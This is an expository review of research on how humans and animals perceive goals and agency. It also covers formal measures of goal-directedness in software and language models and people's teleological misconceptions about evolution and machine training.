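*Chimpanzees attribute agency to virtual animals, but not to self-propelled shapes* (Rapport Munro, Allritz and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that neither children nor adults treat a strange object as an intentional agent if it moves by itself but at random. They do if it chooses one of two targets, goes round an obstacle, or responds to what something else does. This contradicts an older idea that people recognise agents because agents start moving without a push. *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) similarly contrasts infants' reasoning about goals with theories in which they rely on motion cues.

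Self-started motion suggests that a thing has its own source of energy, but not that it brings about any outcome. For example, a wind-up toy wandering across a floor moves under its own power but has no destination.

Self-started motion still has some effect. Torabian and Grossman report that a single shape on a blank background can look alive if it changes speed or direction without anything touching it. People don't always distinguish looking alive from looking purposeful. In the Amsterdam experiments described earlier, adults saw intention in more than half of the clips in which shapes moved at random.

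Self-started motion also helps rule out the possibility that something else is moving the object. Rapport Munro and colleagues describe infants who took a featureless object for an agent when it moved in a goal-directed way, but not when a rod ran from it out of view, because something at the other end might have been moving it. An adult who knows that a company runs her video feed may reason similarly and attribute the goal to the company rather than the feed.

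### Five experiments with boxes on wheels

Most of these studies combine several cues. Pohl, Nikolovska and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution of Selfhood Based on Simple Behavioral Cues*, tried to change one at a time. They filmed small robots, essentially boxes on wheels, driving among cardboard cubes. They ran five experiments, each with 80 participants recruited online in the UK. Participants watched five short videos of a robot that showed a particular cue and five of a robot that did not, then rated both robots on scales from 0 to 100. In the instructions, the researchers called the robots "entities" to avoid suggesting that they were alive.

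The agency ratings came out as follows.

| Cue | Robot with the cue | Comparison robot | Which had more agency? | t(79) | t/√80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causality | hits a cube and pushes it along | stops when it touches the cube | comparison robot | 2.98 | 0.33 |
| Equifinality | always stops in the gap between the two closest cubes | stops beside one of the other cubes | robot with the cue | 4.22 | 0.47 |
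| Efficiency | takes the shorter path to a strip of tape | takes the longer path to the same strip | robot with the cue | 2.30 | 0.26 |
| Learning | takes the better path on its second run | repeats its earlier mistake | robot with the cue | 5.77 | 0.65 |
| Context sensitivity | stays among cubes of one colour | drives through both colours | not analysed | – | – |

The statistic t is the average difference between a participant's two ratings, divided by the standard error of that average. The 79 is the number of participants minus one. Dividing t by √80 expresses the average difference as a number of standard deviations, which makes the experiments easier to compare. By this measure, the effect of learning was about two and a half times that of efficiency.

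The efficient robot scored 52.96 for agency and the inefficient one 48.36. So a box that took a needlessly long route still scored close to the middle of the scale, and taking the short route added less than five points. That difference has a p-value of 0.024, which would not be significant after a standard correction for the nine scales on which Pohl and colleagues compared the robots. The correction would require a p-value below about 0.006. The other three agency results would meet that threshold.

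Participants rated the inefficient robot as more humanlike, at 48.54 against 33.12, and thought its speed was more like a person's. A robot can therefore seem more goal-directed but less human, so a questionnaire about humanlike qualities could fail to detect that people recognized a goal.

The causality experiment had an unexpected result. Participants agreed that the robot that pushed cubes had more effect on its surroundings, but they rated the robot that stopped as more intelligent, more aware of its surroundings and higher in agency. Pohl and colleagues suggest that the pushing looked mindless. Evidently, a thing that affects its surroundings doesn't look purposeful if it seems to do so by blundering into them.

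In the context experiment, participants did not clearly rate the two robots differently on any of the qualities the researchers had tried to vary (p = 0.059). Pohl and colleagues therefore did not analyse agency. The videos may have failed to convey the cue, so the experiment is not evidence that sensitivity to context is unimportant.

### One cue colours the rest

Participants often inferred more than the videos showed. In the equifinality experiment, neither robot touched a cube, yet participants rated the robot that stopped in the gap as better able to affect its surroundings. In the learning experiment, the robot that learned scored higher on all six qualities the researchers asked about, including how humanlike its speed was.

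Pohl and colleagues compare this to the halo effect, the tendency to assume that a person with one good quality, such as good looks, has others, such as intelligence. They offer two explanations. Thinking of one quality may bring the others to mind, or the everyday meanings of words like "efficient" and "aware" may overlap so much that people cannot rate them separately. The experiments don't distinguish between the two.

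The halo effect makes it hard to say which cue raised the agency ratings. Participants may have decided that one robot was cleverer and rated it higher on everything. The procedure may have encouraged this, because everyone saw the two robots in alternation and then rated their qualities before rating their agency. Some of the earlier questions asked whether a robot seemed to act intentionally or to desire something, which could have prompted participants to think about minds.

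If a halo also occurs with software, a user who notices one purposeful pattern in a program's behaviour may go on to recognise the rest of what it does. She may also credit the program with foresight it doesn't have.

### Did the robot use different means?

The label "equifinality" is too strong for what that experiment tested. The robot kept ending up in the same kind of place, but nothing blocked its way, so participants saw no clear test of whether it would change its means to get there. The higher agency rating shows that a consistent outcome makes a thing look more like an agent, but not that people respond to flexibility.

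The learning experiment came closer to isolating equifinality. In some of its videos, two robots each drove down a path on the first run, met an obstacle, turned back and reached the target by another path. They differed only on the second run, when one went straight to the open path and the other tried the blocked one again. The large difference in perceived agency therefore reflects learning from a failure, since any effect of changing route applied to both robots. To isolate equifinality, researchers would need to compare a robot that goes round a new obstacle with one that gives up.

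The results are also harder to interpret because a person drove all the robots by remote control. The movements served the driver's goals. Participants who gave a robot a high agency score responded correctly to the cue by the standard of this literature, but they credited the machine with the driver's purpose. This is the reverse of attributing a machine's goals to its makers.

### Chimpanzees and the shape of a rival

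Results from chimpanzees suggest that appearance may sometimes matter more than behaviour. Rapport Munro and colleagues had six chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo hunt virtual pigs and boars on a touchscreen for fruit. In some trials, the prey went instead to a rival, which was a macaque, a capuchin, a blue cube or a red pyramid. For each chimpanzee, one monkey and one shape moved towards the prey, while the other two stood next to it until it fell over.

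The researchers recorded whether each chimpanzee directed an emotional response at the rival, most often by banging on its image. The chimpanzees responded this way significantly more often to monkeys than to shapes (p = 0.004). Whether the rival moved made no significant difference (p = 0.06).

Frustration alone doesn't explain this well, because the chimpanzees lost their fruit to shapes as often as to monkeys. They also attacked rivals that had left the prey alone, 24 times with monkeys and twice with shapes. Some chimpanzees put off collecting their own prey to do it.

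The paper's title says that chimpanzees do not attribute agency to self-propelled shapes, but the evidence is weaker than that. With only six animals and a p-value of 0.06, a real effect of movement is quite possible, and Rapport Munro and colleagues call the result a trend that deserves further study. The moving monkeys also walked on their legs while the shapes glided, so the chimpanzees may have responded to the gait.

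The moving shapes started by themselves, and each went straight for one kind of prey and moved away from the other, which looks like a preference. If the chimpanzees took no notice of this, they overlooked something that behaved as though it had a goal. But banging on a screen is a way to threaten a rival, so a chimpanzee might have understood where the pyramid was heading and not thought it worth threatening.

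### Bad outcomes

How a thing treats others can also affect whether it seems to have a goal. Hamlin and Baron (2014), in *Agency Attribution in Infancy*, showed six-month-olds a toy horse struggling to open a box. Half of the babies saw a mechanical claw help the horse lift the lid, and the rest saw the claw slam the lid shut.

All the babies then watched the claw reach repeatedly for one of two toys. The researchers swapped the toys' positions, and the claw reached either for the same toy in its new place or for the other toy, which was now where the first had been. A baby who thinks the claw's goal is a particular toy should look longer when it reaches for the other one. Of the 20 babies who had seen the claw slam the lid, 16 looked longer at the reach for the other toy, compared with 9 of the 20 who had seen it help.

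Hamlin and Baron repeated the experiment with another claw in place of the horse, so that slamming the lid harmed no one. In this version, only 11 of 20 babies looked longer after the slam. This suggests that the earlier result was due to the harm to the horse, not the noise or movement.

The evidence is weaker than it appears from the headline numbers. The direct comparison between the two experiments was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). Hamlin and Baron also report that they added four babies to each group after a first analysis, which increases the risk of a chance finding.

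Adults show a similar tendency. Hamlin and Baron cite a study in which people guessed whether a game's outcomes came from an outside agent or from chance. They tended to attribute losses to an agent and gains and neutral results to chance, even though they knew all outcomes were equally likely. This lends some support to the earlier argument that people have little reason to suspect a recommender has a goal while it is working well.

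### When nothing visible moves

Observers saw goals in cardboard triangles, a paper tube and a box on wheels, none of which had a face or limbs. But all of these objects moved, and the observers could usually see the whole scene. Participants in Pohl and colleagues' study looked down on the robot, the obstacles, both paths and the finishing line. If they had seen only where the robot stopped, they could not have told the efficient robot from the inefficient one, because both stopped at the same line. Users of a recommender system, by contrast, see only the outcome.

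A few findings concern cues other than visible movement. Beier and Carey (2013) note that earlier work suggests infants have a mechanism that detects when something reacts to their own behaviour, and that this mechanism is "amodal", meaning not tied to one sense. If so, a thing that only beeped in reply might be enough to trigger it. Rapport Munro and colleagues also list the exchange of signals among the cues that lead people to see an agent.

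A recommender also reacts to its user, but it may take days to do so, and she may not connect the change with anything she did. Schlottmann and colleagues explain that in simpler displays, a delay of half a second or less is enough to stop adults from seeing one square push another. Their experiments with squares do not establish whether a delay also hides the sort of reaction that suggests an agent.

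People can also infer an agent from results alone, as the adults in the game study did without seeing anyone act. Hamlin and Baron also describe 12-month-olds who looked longer when something inanimate seemed to have stacked blocks neatly than when an agent had. These studies varied how good or orderly a result was, but not whether something had reached it efficiently or by a new route after the old one failed. None of the experiments described here presented efficiency or equifinality as text, numbers or a log, so they don't show whether someone who read that a program had hit the same target by five different routes would see a goal in it, as people do when they watch a box steer around cubes.

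## Looking for efficient and flexible goal pursuit in software

A person with the right records can check software for both efficiency and equifinality without seeing anything move. Time, money or computation takes the place of distance, and an efficient program reaches its outcome with the least available. A changed constraint, such as a failed connection, takes the place of the wall. A log of the program's actions takes the place of the film, but it must also show the options the program did not take. An entry such as "sent by route B" is evidence of efficiency only if the reader knows how much time, money or computation routes A and C would have used.

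In an invented example, a network router, which passes data towards its destination, loses the link it is using three times. Each time, three routes remain, and it takes the most efficient one. An engineer reading the log compares two hypotheses, that the router pursues efficient delivery and that it picks routes at random. Under the first, she expects it to choose the most efficient route with probability 0.9, which allows for some errors. Under the second, the probability is 1/3. Each choice therefore multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 1/3 = 2.7, and three choices by 2.7³, or about 19.7. If she started with odds of 1 to 10 that the router pursues efficient delivery, she ends with odds of about 2 to 1.

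A customer whose data passes through the router can't make this calculation. She sees a web page load, but not the available routes, how they compare or which links failed, and the better the router works around failures, the less she notices. Someone watching recommended videos doesn't see the alternatives either, and rarely learns that something forced the program to change its method. Almost any hypothesis predicts what these users see about equally well, so their likelihood ratios stay near 1 and they keep the opinions they started with.

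### Why a router does not seem like an agent

Few people would call the router an agent, even after reading the log. One good reason is that the calculation compared the goal only with random choice, and nobody who knows how routers work thinks they choose at random. A router keeps a ranked table of routes and follows the rule of using the highest-ranked route that still works. This rule also predicts each choice with a probability of about 0.9, so the likelihood ratio between the goal and the rule is about 1, and the log isn't evidence for one over the other.

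However, the router can follow this rule and still have a goal. Because it follows the rule, it reliably gets data delivered when links fail, which makes it goal-directed in the sense defined at the start. Someone who denies that it has any goal therefore overlooks this one.

Someone who says only that a router isn't an agent may have a more demanding notion of agency in mind. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) describes two notions that Wooldridge and Jennings set out in 1995. The weak one requires autonomy, interaction with other agents, timely responses to the environment and some initiative towards goals. A router that works out its routes from messages exchanged with its neighbours arguably comes close to meeting it. The stronger one adds human-like properties such as belief, intention and obligation, and people who mean this one are right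 that a router is not an agent.

### Goal or reflex?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that people are justified in attributing goals to something when doing so helps them predict its behaviour. People take the intentional stance when they predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and the physical stance when they predict its behaviour from physical laws and what it is made of.

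Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation. They contrast agents, which an observer describes by what they optimize, with devices, which an observer describes by how they react to each input. Starting from even odds, the probability that a system is an agent is

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the probability that goal-based descriptions give to the observed behaviour, averaged over many possible goals, and M_d is the same average for reaction rules.

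The test used a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. In a device description, the triangle's last move and whatever is directly in front of it determine its next move. In an agent description, the triangle is heading for one of the balloons and usually makes a best move. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each average, so a lower number means a better description.

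| What the triangle did | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Went in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

A difference of 6.85, as for the magenta balloon, means odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The clumsy trip to the blue balloon gives odds of about 98,000 to 1. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the detours. Efficiency is therefore not essential, since a long and fairly consistent approach to a difficult target can be better evidence of an agent than a short, perfect one.

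In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then switched to another. Agent descriptions with a single fixed goal scored 92.14, worse than the device descriptions at 64.49 (lower is better). When Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change, the agent score improved to 30.30. An observer who considers too few goals can mistake an agent for a device.

The answer also depends on how simple each description is. Dennett treated the thermostat as a borderline case because "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the room near the chosen temperature". The router is similar. The neural network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo is hard to describe as a device because it consists mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers. Describing it as an agent takes only a few words: "it wants to win". On this test, complicated trained software should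 be easier to see as an agent than a router is, if the observer can see what the software achieves.

### Changing what an action does

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is perfect for stopping the water. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that Orseau's method could mistake the rock for an agent, because the method considers only what a system actually does. They propose that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. The rock would not adapt to a wider pipe, so it is not an agent under this definition.

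Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it goes right, and 0.30 if it goes left. The researchers then put the cheese mostly on the left and let the mouse learn this over repeated trials. If it starts going left, the cheese was its reason for going right. In the full method, they change each part of a system in this way, record which changes alter which decisions, and infer from the pattern what goals the decisions serve.

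A thermostat fails the test. If someone rewires the heater to cool the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them, and they treat machine training the same way. By this standard, a person who attributes the thermostat's purpose to its makers is not mistaken.

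The router passes in some respects and fails in others. If an engineer swaps two cables and the neighbouring routers report the new costs, the router changes its routes. But if a link reports that it is working while losing everything sent over it, a router that relies on those reports will keep using it. Strictly speaking, the router pursues the lowest reported cost, and it delivers data only as long as the reports are true.

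Kenton and colleagues also apply the test to a recommender. To stop such systems from pushing users towards more predictable opinions, earlier researchers proposed that the system maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks. Their diagram suggested that it would then have no incentive to change anyone's opinions. But if engineers build the model from past clicks, a change in how people react to content also changes the predictions, and therefore the recommendations. On this test, the system is then influencing opinions in a goal-directed way. The earlier researchers may have had another kind of model in mind, but the case suggests that even specialists with a diagram of a system can overlook what it steers towards.

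### Scoring a goal against chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, wanted a matter of degree, and they call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). They first choose a candidate goal. For each level of success at it, they construct the most random behaviour that achieves that level, so as to assume as little as possible about the system. They then find which of these behaviours best predicts what the system does, and subtract how well random guessing would predict it:

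MEG = max over π* of E[Σ (ln π*(D) − ln(1/n))]

Here π*(D) is the probability of the system's actual decision D under the constructed behaviour, n is the number of options, and the sum is over all decisions.

For a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction scores 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess between two directions scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese has the same MEG, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's location.

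The router's three perfect choices among three routes would score 3 × ln 3, or about 3.30, which is also the maximum. But MEG compares a goal with chance, so a high score doesn't show that a goal describes the router better than its rule does.

Success at an easy task is weak evidence of a goal. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid world, and the system's score for goal-directedness toward that area fell, although it still behaved optimally. Similarly, if a viewer would keep watching almost any video, her long sessions are little evidence that the recommender is steering her.

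Calculating MEG requires trying out other behaviours in the same environment, so a record of past behaviour isn't enough. A video platform could do this, but a researcher outside the company usually could not. The result also depends on which variables the researcher measures. A program that strongly steers watch time may score low if the researcher measures only clicks. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't necessarily mean there is none.

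### Do language models try their hardest?

A system can fail because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

where R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random and R* is what it would achieve by fully using its abilities. In an invented example, random stacking gives a tower of 15 cm, the model could manage 18 cm, and it builds one of 17 cm. Its GD is then 2/3.

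They estimated R* by testing each ability separately. In one task, models had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks, using measurements that were off by about 10%. The models could repeat a measurement to get a better estimate. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure again, then started building without doing so.

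None of the eight models appeared fully goal-directed on the tower task or on one that combined all the abilities, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that the shortfall could be due to chance. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. Everitt and colleagues ran the tests in March and April 2025, so the results don't show how current models behave. The tests also measured only how fully a model pursued the goal stated in its instructions. A model trained to finish quickly may have seemed less goal-directed on the tower task because it was pursuing speed.

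In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to the experiments with balls and barriers. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model, navigate grids written as text. All of its moves were optimal in open grids, and 66.6% were optimal in mazes. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, so the model was not just repeating a fixed sequence of moves. When it needed a key to open a door, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

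The model also picked up keys it didn't need. With the door removed, it did so in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. An observer who saw only these runs might think it wanted keys.

The researchers also trained a second network to reconstruct a map from the model's internal activity, showing where the model placed itself, the walls and the goal. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. Many apparent failures may therefore be sensible moves based on a mistaken map, in which case judging by behaviour alone would underestimate how goal-directed the model was. Some of these matches must be luck, though, because there were only four possible moves. Arghal and colleagues also could not reliably change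 the model's moves by altering the activity they had decoded, so they have not shown that the model uses this map to choose its moves.

Neither study reports a test like the router example, in which something blocks a working method halfway through. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes measuring this kind of persistence but gives no results.

### Numbers that sort themselves

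Sorting algorithms are short programs that put lists in order, and generations of computer science students have learned them. Normally one program compares and moves all the numbers. In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) instead gave each number, or "cell", its own rule. In their version of bubble sort, a cell swaps with its left neighbour if it is smaller than that neighbour, or with its right neighbour if it is larger. They also froze some cells, which then did not move when their rule required it.

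The cells still sorted themselves, and they left fewer errors than the ordinary versions when some cells were frozen. Zhang and colleagues were most interested in what they call delayed gratification, where the list becomes less ordered and then more ordered than before. Their score for it in bubble sort rose from 0.24 with no frozen cells to 0.29, 0.32 and 0.37 with one, two and three. Random wandering would also produce setbacks, but they argue that it would not produce more of them as obstacles were added. Since the code contains no instruction for going around a frozen cell, they see this as an unexpected ability to solve problems.

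They then mixed cells that followed different rules. Although no cell could detect another's rule, cells with the same rule gathered together during sorting. The share of cells next to one of their own kind started at 0.5 and peaked at 0.72, 0.65 and 0.69 for the three pairs of rules. In control runs, where the two kinds had different labels but the same rule, the peaks were 0.65, 0.61 and 0.57.

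Zhang and colleagues count a state as a system's goal if the system can, at least to some extent, still reach it despite obstacles. By that definition, the list has the goal of being in order, much as the router has the goal of delivery. They make a reasonable case that people who wrote every line of a program may still not know what it does, and should test it with obstacles to find out.

A sceptic can accept all the measurements and explain them without attributing problem-solving to the cells. A frozen cell blocks some swaps, so the others happen in a different order, and the overall order dips and recovers as a by-product. No cell tracks the overall order. Zhang and colleagues describe the rules as "purely open-loop with no feedback". If a swap had the opposite effect, the cells would carry on swapping, so they fail Kenton's test. The score divides the net gain by the size of the setback,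 so smaller setbacks can raise it, as can more backtracking. In insertion sort the score rose only from 1.1 to 1.19, and in selection sort it showed no clear trend.

The clustering also has a simple explanation, which Zhang and colleagues themselves give. Selection sort is faster than the other two, so its cells reach their places first and end up together. When the list contained repeated numbers, which can stay clustered without being out of order, clusters lasted to the end only in the pairs that included selection sort, which fits this explanation well. Zhang and colleagues still suggest that the clustering may aim for a specific value, such as 0.69.

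Disturbing a finished list would show the difference between reaching a value and aiming for it. If someone swapped a 3 and an 8, the cells would put them back in order. If someone broke up the clusters by swapping cells with equal numbers but different rules, no cell would move, because each rule moves a cell only when the numbers are unequal. Order is therefore a much better candidate for a goal than clustering.

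### What to score a miss against

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no objective measure is possible. They say a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They imagine MacDermott's mouse in a grid with no cheese. Its MEG score would be zero whatever it did, so the score can't show whether the mouse is looking for cheese. They also ask how anyone could tell the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it by a certain margin. And when two mice respond to each other's choices, the calculations can quickly become unmanageable. This problem also applies to a recommender and a viewer who adapt to each other.

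If Rajcic and Søgaard are right that there is no fact about whether a system has a goal, nobody can be wrong for failing to see one. But researchers can score people's answers without settling that question if they specify the outcome, the alternative explanation and the disturbance. For example, there is a fact about whether the router still delivers after a link fails, and about whether a fixed list of routes would have done the same. Their objection does show that "Does it have a goal?" is too vague a question to score.

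Researchers could ask users of a video recommender to predict how their watch time would change if the site removed their favourite channel. A user who thinks the feed is a fixed list should expect her watch time to fall and stay down. A user who thinks the feed adjusts to increase watch time should expect it to try other videos until her watch time at least partly recovers. The company could then remove the channel for some users and compare the predictions with the results. This would test whether people understand what the system does, even if they would never call it an agent or they attribute its purpose to the company.

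## How people explain evolution, and what that suggests about machine training

Natural selection produced eyes and wings without planning them. It is an optimizer in the sense defined at the start because it retains the variants in a population that leave more surviving offspring. Psychologists and science teachers have studied for decades how people explain its results. The mistakes people make are indirect evidence of how they might understand machine training, which also produces capable systems without anyone designing each part.

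### Why rocks are pointy

The research starts with a more basic habit, explaining things by what they are for. Kelemen (1999), in *Why Are Rocks Pointy?*, showed 48 American schoolchildren and 16 undergraduates pictures of prehistoric animals and of things found where the animals lived: a pointy rock, a still pond, a sand dune and a green stone. She asked them to choose the explanation that made most sense to them. One explanation for the rock was that bits of stuff had piled up over a long time, which is a physical cause. The other gave a purpose that served either the rock itself (animals wouldn't sit on it and smash it) or others (itchy animals could scratch themselves on it).

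The table shows how often each group chose the purpose for the rock, pond, dune and stone.

| Group | Purpose serving the thing itself | Purpose serving others | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grade (about 7 years old) | 78% | 63% | 71% |
| Second grade (about 8) | 72% | 78% | 75% |
| Fourth grade (about 10) | 44% | 69% | 57% |
| Undergraduates | 13% | 9% | 11% |

Overall, the fourth graders picked the purpose about half the time, as someone choosing at random would, though they clearly preferred purposes that served others. Eleven of the 16 undergraduates never chose a purpose for a nonliving thing.

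The children might have thought they were playing make-believe. So in a second study, Kelemen first explained how clouds form, without mentioning any purpose, and asked a new group of children to think like scientists. Only the fourth graders showed any shift towards physical explanations. Kelemen calls the children's habit of seeing purposes in all kinds of things "promiscuous teleology".

An earlier study by the psychologist Frank Keil had suggested otherwise. He asked children why a plant and an emerald were green, and second graders preferred an explanation based on purpose for the plant and a physical cause for the emerald. Kelemen objects to how he worded the purpose, as being green "helps there be more of them". People talk about helping living things, so children may have avoided that answer for a stone because of the phrase. Her own wording may also have affected the answers, because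 "bits of stuff piled up" doesn't explain why a rock came to a point, and some children may have chosen the purpose because it at least accounted for the shape.

### Adults in a hurry

Adults who reject such purposes on reflection accept more of them when they have to answer fast. In one experiment, undergraduates judged whether statements were good or bad explanations, at high speed, at moderate speed or with no time limit. Those under time pressure accepted significantly more explanations that gave a scientifically unwarranted purpose, of the kind "The sun shines so that plants can grow." They made no more mistakes than the others on control statements, so time pressure had not just made them careless.

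Scientific training evidently doesn't remove the tendency to accept purpose-based explanations. Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013), in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, tested physicists, chemists and geologists, who explicitly reject such explanations in their work. According to Rottman et al. (2017), these scientists became markedly more willing to accept unscientific explanations of this kind when they had to answer quickly, as did college students and humanities professors. The control statements again showed no matching effect.

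The usual interpretation is that people see a purpose at first and correct that impression if they have time. This would also explain why people who do well on the Cognitive Reflection Test accept fewer explanations based on purpose. The test contains questions with a tempting wrong answer, such as "first" when the question is what place a runner is in after overtaking the person in second place. High scorers may have the same first impression as everyone else but be better at suppressing it.

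Haste could also change how people read the sentence. They may approve it because sunlight does help plants grow. In an earlier study, Kelemen asked preschoolers whether a tiger was "made for something", like walking, or whether walking was just something it could do. They tended to say it was made for something, so the children, at least, were not just reporting what tigers do. Adults who can only call a sentence a good or bad explanation can't make this distinction in their answers.

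### Purposes that nobody intended

A teleological explanation doesn't have to involve an agent. *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* counts two kinds as uncontroversial. One applies to things people make. For example, a chair exists for sitting on because somebody built it for that. The other explains biological traits through a "consequence aetiology". For example, animals have eyes today because earlier eyes helped their owners survive by letting them see.

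The same reasoning applies to a trained network. Suppose part of a network responds to edges in pictures, and training strengthened this part because it reduced errors. An engineer can correctly say that the part is there to find edges, even though nobody put it there.

Researchers disagree about whether ordinary people have a designer in mind when they talk about purposes. Kelemen suggests that children often see people use things for a purpose and conclude that some unspecified agent designed those things for that purpose. *Religion and Morality* reviews some evidence that fits this suggestion. Young children prefer creationist explanations of nature whether or not they grow up among Christian fundamentalists, and the two groups diverge only later. But upbringing can matter quite early. Diesendruck and Haber found that by age six, secular Israeli children had a weaker and narrower preference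 for purposes than orthodox children.

Interviews with older students suggest that some accept the language of purpose without believing in an agent. Tamir and Zohar interviewed 28 Israeli students in 1991. In Grade 12, 75% accepted explanations that gave a purpose, but only 42% believed that animals other than humans wish, try or strive. At least a third of the Grade 12 students must therefore have accepted a purpose without believing that animals do these things, though that is only a handful of people. In Jungwirth's earlier tests, however, most students took descriptions of adaptation in human terms literally.

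*Students’ “teleological misconceptions” in evolution education* argues that the problem is the "design stance", the assumption that something exists because it was made for a purpose, and not the idea of purpose itself. On this view, a student who says that eyes are for seeing is wrong only if she also thinks that somebody made them for that purpose.

The distinction also affects how researchers should interpret what people say about software. A user who says that her feed "is there to keep me watching" has explained it by its purpose. She may think that something in the feed pursues that purpose, or she may mean that its makers designed it for that purpose, just as a chair is made for sitting.

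### A species that changes all at once

Natural selection has two steps. Offspring differ from their parents in ways unrelated to what they need, and then those with helpful differences leave more offspring of their own. If dark moths survive better on sooty trees, the share of dark moths rises from one generation to the next, though no individual moth turns darker.

Shtulman (2006), in *Qualitative differences between naïve and scientific theories of evolution*, tested whether people understand this. He gave 30 questions to 42 high school and college students and three biologists. He told them to answer according to Darwin's theory whether or not they believed it, so disbelief in evolution should not have affected the answers much.

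In one task, participants shaded five rows of moth outlines, 25 in all, to show samples collected at five dates in the nineteenth century. Only 22% drew something close to the right pattern, in which each row contains more dark moths than the last. Another 47% showed the whole population darkening together, and the rest drew neither pattern. These percentages appear to include the biologists, so the students alone probably did slightly worse.

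Another question concerned woodpeckers with beaks an inch long, whose only food lived an inch and a half under the bark. Shtulman asked whether a chick would grow a longer beak than its parents or a shorter one, or whether both were equally likely. The last answer is correct, and 42% chose it, explaining that mutations are random. But 36% said the beak would be longer because the birds needed longer beaks to survive.

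Shtulman classed 19 participants as "transformationists" because they consistently treated a species as changing as a whole. They used phrases such as "need to", "have to" and "in order to" three times as often as the participants who understood selection. He warns against reading too much into such wording, since Darwin also used the language of purpose.

A better test of whether the transformationists imagined an agent was to ask them for comparisons. Participants read four reasons why a youth basketball team might have won more games than the season before, then picked the one most like Darwin's explanation of adaptation:

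- More people had tried out for the same number of places (49% chose this, the correct answer).
- Each returning player had grown taller (22%).
- Any athlete who plays for more than one season will improve (16%).
- Each player had practised harder (13%).

Only the last reason involves deliberate effort. Over five such questions, transformationists on average chose the comparison with effort once and the comparisons with growth or an automatic tendency 3.7 times. When they wrote that a species "needed" to change, most of them seem to have imagined something more like a child growing than an athlete training.

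Studies of other groups suggest that poor understanding is common. In 1984, Brumby found that 10% of 150 first-year medical students in Australia understood natural selection well. Bishop and Anderson tested 110 Michigan undergraduates who were not studying biology, and at most 17% understood that evolution changes the proportions of traits in a population. Even direct teaching tends to improve understanding only modestly. One possible reason is that in daily life people mostly need to know about whole species, such as that tigers are dangerous, and gain little from noticing how individual tigers differ.

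### Right about the beak, wrong about the process

People see purposes in rocks, which have none, and overlook the process that fitted the woodpecker's beak to its food. The two errors need not come from the same habit of mind, because the first is a judgement about an outcome and the second about what produced it.

People can see that a long beak is suited to reaching deeply buried insects, and the fit suggests a purpose, but they can't see the short-beaked birds that starved. A student may therefore say correctly that the beak is for reaching insects and still believe that each chick grows the beak it needs. She recognizes the function but misses the optimizer, natural selection. A question such as "What is this for?" would show only that she recognizes the function.

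### Gradient descent with a single number

Engineers train most neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a network in the direction that reduces its error. A large network contains billions of these numbers, but one is enough to show the method. Suppose the error is (w − 3)². Its slope at any point is 2(w − 3), and each step subtracts the slope multiplied by a step size, here 0.1:

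new w = w − 0.1 × 2(w − 3)

| Steps taken | Starting from 0 | Starting from 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 7.48 |
| 3 | 1.464 | 6.584 |
| 20 | 2.965 | 3.081 |

Each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 3. If someone changed w to 50 halfway through, it would move back towards 3. This is the same equifinality that makes a moving box look like an agent. The procedure is goal-directed in the sense defined at the start, although it has no desire to reach 3. In real training, the data determine the best values, and engineers neither know them beforehand nor write them into the formula.

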